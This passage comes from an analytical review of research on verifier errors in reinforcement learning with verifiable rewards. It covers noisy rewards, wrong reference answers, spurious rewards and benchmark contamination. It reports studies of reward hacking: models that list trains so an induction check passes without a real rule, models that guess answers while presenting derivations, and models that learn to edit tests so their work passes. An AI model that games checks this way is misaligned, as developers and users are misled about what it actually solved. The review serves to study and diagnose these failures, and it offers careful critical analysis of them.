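They find two forces that can raise h. One appears when the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. This might happen, for example, when a policy learns to sound like a confident solver. The other appears when accepted errors make up more of the rewarded responses, which gives them more influence on the next update and can produce still more of them.

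This feedback does not always occur, because the first force can also work against accepted errors. The analysis uses ordinary gradient ascent, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO the largest gap in the field.

### A smaller error can do more harm

Egashira and colleagues also halved the tolerance by accepting near misses on only one side of the true value. This one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, so its initial false-positive rate is lower, but it produced worse results, especially for OLMo.

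Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the true answer is 79.637 and the verifier accepts anything within 10%, from about 71.7 to 87.6. An uncertain policy is most likely to pass if its guesses center on the middle of this range, which is the true answer. If the verifier accepts only answers from 79.637 up to 87.6, the middle is about 83.6, and the same strategy leads the policy to overestimate.

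Even a very small tolerance can affect the training of a model that is already good at the task. With an instruction-tuned Qwen model, training collapsed at the larger tolerances and reached a plateau only when Egashira and colleagues reduced the tolerance to 0.0001, the value used in the cascade that Xin audited. Long decimal sums are an extreme case because near misses are easy to produce, but the result is further reason to require exact equality where the answer is exact. The "python" rule did not affect the same model because the model never wrote the word during training.

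A very high rate of false negatives did less damage. One verifier rejected every response in English, so nearly all correct answers scored 0 at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic after a long delay, but a developer who wanted readable English answers would still have a problem that accuracy doesn't measure.

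Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier's false negatives cover a whole class of problems, so that it rejects every answer, the policy can learn nothing from those problems. Combining errors can also have odd effects. When the verifier both rejected English and rewarded "Certainly", OLMo collapsed completely, but Qwen's learning was only delayed, because it wrote in Chinese and so avoided the word.

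### What occasional true checks can do

Developers may be able to use an accurate verifier for a few steps even if they can't use it for the whole run. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the true one at regular intervals. When they used the true verifier on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, though slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the true verifier on every second step.

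In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. Because the faulty verifier then accepted everything, it contributed no signal, and the policy learned only from the true checks. This explains why learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. It also means the policy could easily start giving wrong answers again if the true checks stopped.

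The main pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, so it is fairly well supported for this task. But Egashira and colleagues planted the triggers themselves and note that real verifiers may have several interacting faults that depend on the problem as well as the response.

### Learning from wrong reference answers

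Wrong reference answers cause systematic errors even with a perfect checker. If a problem's reference is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so the false-negative rate is 100% and J can only be zero or negative.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines an existing data set in which every reference was supposedly a wrong answer by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier work had found that training on such data lowered MATH-500 scores by less than 5 points. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the references and found that eight were correct. These eight were false negatives, which the checker had rejected either because the problem had several valid answers or because it did not recognise an equivalent form.

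They used language models, Math-Verify and manual checks to find such cases and removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. They then trained the same Qwen model with GRPO. Training with entirely wrong references gave lower accuracy than training with clean ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. The average drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

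With one attempt per problem, the model still did better than before training. However, it did no better than a model rewarded just for putting something in a box, so it had probably learned mainly to give its answers in the right form. With more than one attempt per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

The training reward, however, was 149% higher with wrong references than with clean ones, because the wrong references were answers that the model already tended to give. In what Zhu and Kang call a confirmation-bias loop, training rewarded the model's usual mistakes and did little to encourage other answers. The model's responses also became 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than those of the model trained on clean data.

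Using random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references was even worse, and left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A response would rarely match such a number, but a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, so a few chance matches may have had a large influence.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) seems to disagree. It replaced reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and found that Qwen models still generalised to new problems when almost all the references were corrupted. Llama models earned high training rewards but generalised less well.

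The two results may be compatible, since a model can improve on its starting point and still fall well short of one trained on clean data. This study also counted an answer as wrong if the verifier gave it no reward, so the most frequent rejected answer could sometimes be a correct one in an unexpected form. Zhu and Kang found this problem, among others, in the earlier data.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected examples. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original examples than with the corrected ones. The task isn't mathematics, and 600 examples is a small training set, but the errors are natural and the models are much larger than those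 in most of this research.

### Is noise harmless or destructive?

The two claims mostly concern different kinds of error. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used references that matched the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang go too far when they call the earlier findings of robustness invalid because of contaminated data, since Lv and colleagues did not use the contaminated data set they cleaned. Zhu and Kang's better objection is that real rule-based verifiers do not make errors at random.

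Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow training, but they also lower the final accuracy if training has a fixed length or a penalty for drifting. *Exploitable* errors, which are false positives that the policy can trigger often enough to reinforce, lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit either reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. For example, incomplete tests for programming problems inflated one model's training reward without changing its accuracy on new problems, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

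Wrong references are hard to place in this scheme. Gupta and Joshi put them among the errors that a policy cannot exploit, and no keyword or format triggers them. But Zhu and Kang's model earned far more reward by repeating its own mistakes, which is close to exploitation even if the policy did not have to discover anything new.

This account is mildly reassuring about ordinary checkers for mathematics, whose errors are mostly false negatives, but less so about loose tolerances and model judges. Verifier errors can also reduce accuracy outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which uncorrected noise lowered a small Llama model's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

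The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and Qwen tolerated noise better than Llama in every study here that compared them. The trained models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks are mathematical, and several of the main results come from one run or one pairing of policy and judge.

It is also unclear how a checker's errors change as a policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one model judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They say a similar decline in checkers that use reference answers is only a hypothesis, because hardly anyone has measured those checkers' errors on the policy's own responses throughout training.

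## Can an answer pass without the intended reasoning?

A response can earn full reward without the intended reasoning if the verifier tests something weaker than the task. This can happen even when the verifier isn't faulty, unlike the one that accepted any response containing "python", because the easiest way to pass the test may differ from what the developer intended.

The clearest example comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which studies *inductive reasoning*, or finding a general rule that explains a set of examples. Many different rules can fit the same examples, so a program can't check an answer by matching it against a key, as it can for a Knights and Knaves puzzle, which has one solution.

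### A rule for eastbound trains

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. A program picks a hidden rule, generates some trains, and uses the rule to label each train eastbound or westbound. The model receives the trains and their labels and must write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that separates the two groups. The prompt asks for the shortest correct rule, stated as a general condition that could apply to any train.

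The smallest example has two trains:

- train0 has one car, car0, which is red. The train is eastbound.
- train1 has one car, car1, which is blue. The train is westbound.

This rule solves it:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

In Prolog, `:-` means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and", so a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red.

The verifier runs the response as a program instead of comparing its text with the hidden rule, because the same rule can be written with its conditions in another order or with other letters. It checks that the rule is *complete*, which here means that it covers every eastbound train, and *consistent*, which means that it covers no westbound train.

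A much shorter response also passes:

`eastbound(train0).`

The second response covers the only eastbound train. It doesn't cover train1, because Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. So the response is complete and consistent, but it contains no rule. If there were a third train with a red car, the first response would predict that it goes east, while the second would predict nothing useful.

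### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues detect the list with *isomorphic perturbation testing*. The program renames every train and car, leaves the colours and other attributes unchanged, and runs the same response on the renamed task. For example, train0 and car0 might become t1 and c1, and train1 and car1 might become t2 and c2.

| Response | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Covers train0 only, passes | Covers t1 only, passes |
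| train0 is eastbound | Covers train0 only, passes | Covers neither train, fails |
| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | Covers train0 only, passes | Covers neither train, fails |

A response counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. The test needs only the final output, so it works on closed models whose reasoning is hidden.

The last row is a scaled-down version of a response from GPT-5, which wrote one long condition that made a train eastbound if it had any one of a list of particular cars. A format check could reject a plain list of trains, but this condition has the general form that the prompt requires. Helff and colleagues suggest that optimization may also have encouraged the model to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model was trying to follow the prompt, and this is as close as a list can get to the required form.

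Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A response could instead describe each eastbound train by its colours and lengths and join the descriptions with "or". This would pass under any names but be nearly as useless as the list. The program that makes the tasks has access to the hidden rule, so it could label extra trains and test the response on them.

### Which models listed the trains?

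Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The last column below adds the shortcuts on hard tasks to the genuine solutions, which approximates the score the original verifier would have given.

| Model | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts on 250 hard tasks | Hard tasks solved with a real rule | Hard tasks passing the original check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
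| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 184 | 3% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

GPT-5 Nano used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hard tasks and found a real rule on only 3% of them. If the original check had been the only one, GPT-5 Nano would have looked far better at hard induction than GPT-5.

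When Helff and colleagues increased GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons, its shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 (the breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 at high effort). They suggest that some of the extra computation may go into finding ways around the verifier. But real solutions rose much more, from about 548 to 795, so most of the newly passing responses were sound.

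None of the eight models that the researchers classify as not trained with RLVR took the shortcut, and they conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained this way, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They only presume how OpenAI trained its models. Olmo 3, from an open project with a documented RLVR stage, produced no shortcuts in either its 7-billion- or 32-billion-parameter version. Olmo 3.1, which had a longer RLVR stage, took shortcuts in only 13 of 1,000 tasks. The increase in shortcuts with difficulty also depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano, which produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study.

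The same research group has since tested more models in AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which lists 56 combinations of model and effort setting. Thirty of them have no shortcuts, including the newer GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini 3 Flash also has none, and it found real rules on 80.8% of tasks, almost as many as GPT-5. All seven settings with more than 13 shortcuts belong to OpenAI models. More effort doesn't always mean more shortcuts. GPT-5 Nano had 70 at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, while the open model GPT-OSS 120B had 4, 57 and 11.

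So training with verifiable rewards doesn't by itself make a model list the trains. It may matter more whether a model's training included tasks where a list of examples could pass for a rule, but OpenAI's training data isn't public, so nobody outside the company can check.

### Training with and without the loophole

Two training runs provide the direct evidence that a weak check can teach the shortcut. Helff and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice on the train tasks, for about 500 steps each time. One run used the original verifier and the other used the check with new names. They scored the responses from both runs under both checks, with a maximum reward of 10.

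With the original verifier, the reward for passing with the original names and the score under new names rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept climbing while the score under new names levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. In the other run, the two stayed together throughout.

The advantage formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that on a hard task three rollouts attempt a rule and fail, and one lists the trains. Under the original check, only the list earns a reward, so the update makes listing more likely and attempts at induction less likely. If the check renames the trains, all four score 0 and the update changes nothing. A list is easy to write however complicated the hidden rule is, so the policy can always produce one.

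This is good causal evidence about one small model, but it comes from one run of each kind on one benchmark. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to larger models or to mathematical reasoning. The released version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which had undergone Olmo's standard RLVR training, took no shortcuts when they tested it. This suggests that the loophole in this particular verifier caused the shortcuts, since ordinary training with verifiable rewards had not produced them.

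### Right answers by guess-and-check

In the train tasks, the shortcut produces a bad answer that the verifier accepts, but in science and mathematics problems a shortcut can produce a correct answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this *solution hacking* in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They count a correct solution as hacked if it replaces the step the problem is meant to test with a search, a guess or a remembered answer, and gives no valid derivation.

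In one example, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it fits, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its working didn't rule them out. In another example, the model listed the first terms of a sequence, guessed a formula involving the golden ratio, and checked the guess against those terms. A perfect answer checker would accept both final answers.

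Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to Olympiad-style competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Three language models voted on whether each solution was hacked, and no model judged its own work. These are the results for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers judged hacked | Correct and properly derived |
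|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The order changes at the top. GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini derived more of theirs.

Ren and colleagues also report that hacking rises with difficulty, from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages include wrong answers, even though their definition of hacking requires a correct one. The percentages show how often models fall back on guessing, but the third column of the table is more relevant to a reward based on answers.

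The judging is only moderately reliable. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 of the solutions, and the judges agreed with them 75.4% of the time. The judges missed 40 solutions that the experts had labelled as hacked and wrongly flagged 32 clean ones. Ren and colleagues therefore describe all their rates as lower bounds. But the two error counts are close, and a model that rarely hacks produces more clean solutions that the judges might flag, so its measured rate could easily be higher than its true rate.

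### Does answer-only reward cause the guessing?

Ren and colleagues conjecture that rewarding a match with the final answer encourages guessing. Under such a reward, a policy that is stuck does better by guessing and checking than by giving up, and a correct guess receives the same reward as a derived answer. They explicitly do not claim causality, and they ran no training experiment.

The argument is sound but limited, and it fits the earlier calculation for Knights and Knaves, where even a guess certain to be wrong scores higher than no answer. But the paper's comparison of successive models is hard to read as support, because too much else changes between versions to attribute the differences to the reward. The share of responses judged hacked fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1. It also fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus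 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

The kind of answer also seems to matter. The models took shortcuts on 42% of the mathematics problems in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% of problems in one physics benchmark, although the physics problems were among the hardest. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that a whole number is easier to search for than a formula. If they are right, a data set like *DAPO*'s, which rewrites every answer as a whole number to make checking reliable, may also make guess-and-check more rewarding.

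Ren and colleagues then told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest prompt, which made the model commit to a method in advance, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and the model declined to answer 22.5% of the time. They argue that most of the lost accuracy came from answers that were not properly derived, but the share of correct, properly derived answers also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, which is about two fifths of the loss. A less strict prompt, which allowed search where it was the natural method, cut hacked responses from 22.3% to 12.6% and left properly derived answers at 35.1%.

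### What happens to the written reasoning?

Even when a model doesn't guess, rewarding its answer may not ensure a good explanation. In the decision tasks of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The program can check all 124,416 combinations of these features to find which ones determined a decision.

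The outcome-only verifier's selection error of 0.504 is almost guaranteed by how the error is measured, because the verifier always gives equal scores to explanations of the same decision, and each tie counts as half an error.

Training under that verifier taught the model very little. Nearly every rollout had the right decision from the start, so on 137 of 150 steps all the rewards in the group were equal and there was no update. Explanation quality went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error, while an exact reward for the reasons raised it to an average of 0.871. One late rollout earned full reward even though two of the four features its explanation cited had nothing to do with the decision.

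The outcome check in these tasks mostly did not test the explanations. The train verifier did more harm because listing the trains was easier than finding a rule, so the reward encouraged the policy to list them. By contrast, citing an irrelevant feature did not make the decision easier to get right.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how likely the model was to give the same final answer. If the answer is just as likely with almost none of the reasoning, the rest of the text did not influence it. They also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

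A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. After training, the reasoning mattered less on 19 of them, and on 17 it was less sufficient for the other model. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and intersections that led to its answer. On matrix manipulation its accuracy also improved, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

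Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended very low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, or better. The model probably didn't need written reasoning for those puzzles or use what it wrote. That is less alarming than a hack, but the text would still mislead anyone who reads it to learn how the model got its answer.

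### When the policy can change the test

Some training tasks give the model access to files that the verifier relies on. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small task of this kind. The model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and a test then checks its work. But the model can edit both the problem and the test, so it can pass by changing either one. A separate program, hidden from the model, checks its expression against the original numbers.

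Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic despite the imperfect reward.

Earlier training on other models' solutions changed this sharply. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by having it imitate a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues did this with about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the cheating solutions that passed made up about 1.2% of the data, fewer than 200 examples.

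After this preparation, all the models still cheated very rarely at first. But during reinforcement learning, two of the six that had resisted came to cheat in 80% to 90% of responses. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples first and repeated the training on one of the worst-affected models, cheating stayed close to zero, which is strong evidence that those few examples were responsible. In separate runs with three small models and the total fixed at 2,000 examples, cheating appeared sooner when a higher proportion of the examples contained it.

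The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that gamed them rose from 3% to 38%. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same arithmetic task, with cheating in 10% of the examples, and likewise found that a policy rewarded only for passing the test quickly learned to exploit it.

Khalifa and colleagues say that ordinary mathematics training has no such loophole, because matching the answer is nearly the same as solving the problem. This is fair if the policy can't edit the answer key and the developer wants only the right number, though the thallium example would still pass.

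### Is a right answer enough?

For some tasks, a correct answer is enough. As Gupta and Joshi note, it depends on what the developer intended to reward, and someone who wants to know the factors of a number may not care how a model found them.

One of Ren and colleagues' examples supports this. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates together until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But multiplying the six primes proves that the answer is right, and no other answer is possible because every whole number has only one prime factorization. A more elegant derivation seems to add nothing unless the purpose was to examine the model's number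 theory.

The same method can be legitimate in one problem and a hack in another. Trying candidate answers is fine if the problem allows it and the search covers every case, and recalling the answer is the intended method for questions that test only knowledge.

The objection doesn't apply to the train example, though. The prompt calls for a general rule, so a list of trains is a wrong answer whatever reasoning produced it. A verifier that accepts the list fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is all a correctness reward is supposed to do.

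The objection is also weaker for training than for everyday use. A developer already has the answers to the training problems, so the reward is there to encourage methods that will work on new ones. The shortcuts in this section differ greatly in how well they would do that. Searching near the sixth root works for any product of six consecutive primes of a similar size. Remembering a salt and checking one number works unless another salt has nearly the same share of metal, while a list of trains fails on any train that isn't on it.

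Some tasks need sound reasons as well as correct decisions. If a system blocks a request because of a prior violation but tells the user that a login was missing, the user will log in and get blocked again.

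## Why can scores rise when the reward ignores correctness?

A policy's test scores can rise even when its reward does not favor correct answers. Researchers have improved scores on mathematics benchmarks by rewarding any boxed answer, by rewarding particular wrong answers, and by rewarding responses at random. These results make correctness rewards harder to test, because a rising score is the usual evidence that such a reward works.

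### Five rewards for one model

The best-known results are in *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the reward, which was always 0 or 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
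| Matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting anything in a box | 13.8 |

The rewards for boxes and for wrong answers still contain some information, because a response that matches a wrong label has at least reached an answer and stated it readably. A coin-toss reward contains no information about the response. Every response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should roughly cancel out over time.

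The gains depended heavily on the model. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true rewards, and random rewards left Llama models' scores roughly unchanged or lowered them. The gains also depended on the test. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than all the models in the study, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

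### When a format reward helps and when it ruins a model

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a format reward that checked whether the answer was valid mathematics, but not whether it was right. For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as quickly with this reward as with a correctness reward, and these steps produced about 85% of the total gain. After that, the format-only run levelled off.

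The figures below are average accuracy on MATH-500 and two school competitions, in per cent.

| Starting model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 |

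The format reward produced 91% of the correctness reward's gain for the smaller Qwen model, but only 59% for Llama and 44% for Mathstral. DeepSeek-Math started at 0.3%, probably because it hardly ever gave an answer the checker could read. If so, either reward could raise its score just by making its answers readable.

Xin and colleagues also added a reward for medium-length responses, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average to 56.8, above the 53.0 it reached with the correctness reward. However, 2.2 points of that 3.8-point lead come from two of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME.

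A small open testbed from 2026 produced the opposite result. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained on 100 school word problems with a reward only for using answer tags. The share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, while the model was still learning to use the tags. When accuracy made up 70% of the reward and format the other 30%, both improved.

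The results probably differ in part because the experiments extracted answers differently. The testbed measured accuracy from the last number in the response, with or without tags, so learning the tags couldn't recover lost marks. Xin and colleagues started mostly from base models, which were probably losing marks for answers that the checker couldn't extract. Their format check also required valid mathematics, while the testbed's tags could contain anything. A very small model that already follows instructions may also have had less untapped ability. Because the setups differ in all these ways and the testbed ran each configuration only once, it's unclear which difference matters most.

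### The best extractor was not the best reward

The testbed also compared three ways of extracting an answer. A language model identified the final answer in each of 500 responses, and the extractors were scored against those answers. Each extractor then supplied the reward for a separate training run. The last column gives accuracy on 50 test problems, as judged by the language model. The untrained model scored 46%.

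| Extraction rule | Accepted responses that were right | Right responses accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 70.3% | 96.4% | 46% |
| Last number in the response | 96.2% | 91.4% | 32% |
| Number inside the answer tags | 95.7% | 31.4% | 48% |

The last-number rule was the most reliable overall, but the model trained with it did worst. That could easily be chance, since it got only seven fewer problems right than the untrained model and there was just one run. Whether a training run looks like a success or a failure can also depend on how the model generates its answers in the test. The last column uses the model's most probable token at every step. With random sampling, as in training, the same model's score under the last-number rule rose from 26.5% to 32.5%.

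### Did the tests underrate the untrained model?

The simplest explanation for the gains is that the reported starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their starting scores with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had significantly underreported these scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the untrained model under proper test conditions. Better prompts, answer parsing, sampling settings and token limits could have produced similar gains without training.

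Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the chat template, the standard text that developers wrap around a question, greatly lowered the scores of base Qwen models, which had not trained on it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned it to the score it had reached without the template.

Comparing the trained model with a well-prompted untrained one shows whether training achieved anything that a prompt could not. It does not separate better presentation from better reasoning, because a prompt can change both. To isolate presentation, a researcher could save the untrained model's responses and mark them again with a more forgiving extractor. Any gain would come from better answer extraction, since the responses are unchanged.

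### Did the model remember the test?

Wu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen had been trained on the benchmark problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had it generate the rest. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, despite having only part of each question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and answered 2% correctly.

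This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. To find out whether memory explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained the model on those. An exact decimal answer is hard to hit, so their correctness reward gave partial credit for closeness:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the reference. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and the gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers ruined performance quickly.

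Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from random rewards come from leaked test problems rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics. Their experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations, because it replaced familiar competition problems with long decimal calculations, which are new to Qwen and also hard for it. A cleaner test would use new problems of the kind Qwen already solves well.

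In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model by measuring *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text of problem and answer. Llama's perplexity rose on both.

Yan and colleagues then restored some of the original weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained Qwen model. Accuracy on questions they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on a sample from LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. This shows that those layers contributed to the gains on MATH-500, but it is weaker evidence that the gains came from memory. They classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen if the model's reasoning had improved.

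They found that restoring the same layers lowered accuracy on MinervaMath, another benchmark, from 88% to 72%. Yet in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen could reproduce the ending of only one of 272 MinervaMath problems, so the layers may do something besides recalling answers. In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues damped 50 neurons whenever a MATH-500 question looked memorised. Of 128 answers that training had corrected, 19 became wrong again and 109 stayed right.

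### Does clipping favour likely answers?

Random rewards need a separate explanation because their effects should cancel out. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the higher scores to *clipping*, the rule that limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability.

With a typical limit of 20%, GRPO gives no further credit for raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value, or for lowering it below 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 10% reaches the upper limit at 12%. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so the limits restrict only decreases, which stop at 68%. Over many random rewards, likely tokens should therefore become more likely, and the model should do more of what it already tends to do.

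Memorisation and clipping could together raise scores, since a memorised answer consists of very likely tokens. Experiments that switch clipping off have given conflicting results. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards gave a gain of about 21% with clipping and no reliable gain without it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison over several runs and found that scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. The upper clipping limit applied to at most 0.2% of tokens.

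Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But the unclipped part points in a random direction each time and averages out to roughly zero, so a much smaller correction could still matter if it always pointed the same way. Their experiment is more persuasive, and shows that clipping isn't necessary for a gain. Xin and colleagues' model also improved with clipping switched off, but their reward depended on format and length, so this is not evidence about random rewards.

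### What the starting model contributes

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses, which were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. All the uninformative rewards raised the use of code to around 90% or more, and prompting the model to use code also raised its scores.

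The switch to code can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code every time would have brought the model to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, but random rewards added 21.4 points. The rest must come from higher accuracy within each style, which could include giving more answers in a readable form.

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models gain more from random rewards. In a run without clipping, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, even though it may have seen the test problems. This suggests that memorization is not enough to produce a gain. It doesn't show that a gain can occur without memorization, because Chen and colleagues say the models behind the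 Llama model were also contaminated.

Their theory explains less than the experiments do. They measure the *damage* from random rewards as the total advantage that correct responses lose compared with true rewards. In a group of G responses with n correct ones, before dividing by the standard deviation, the average damage is

n(G − n) / G

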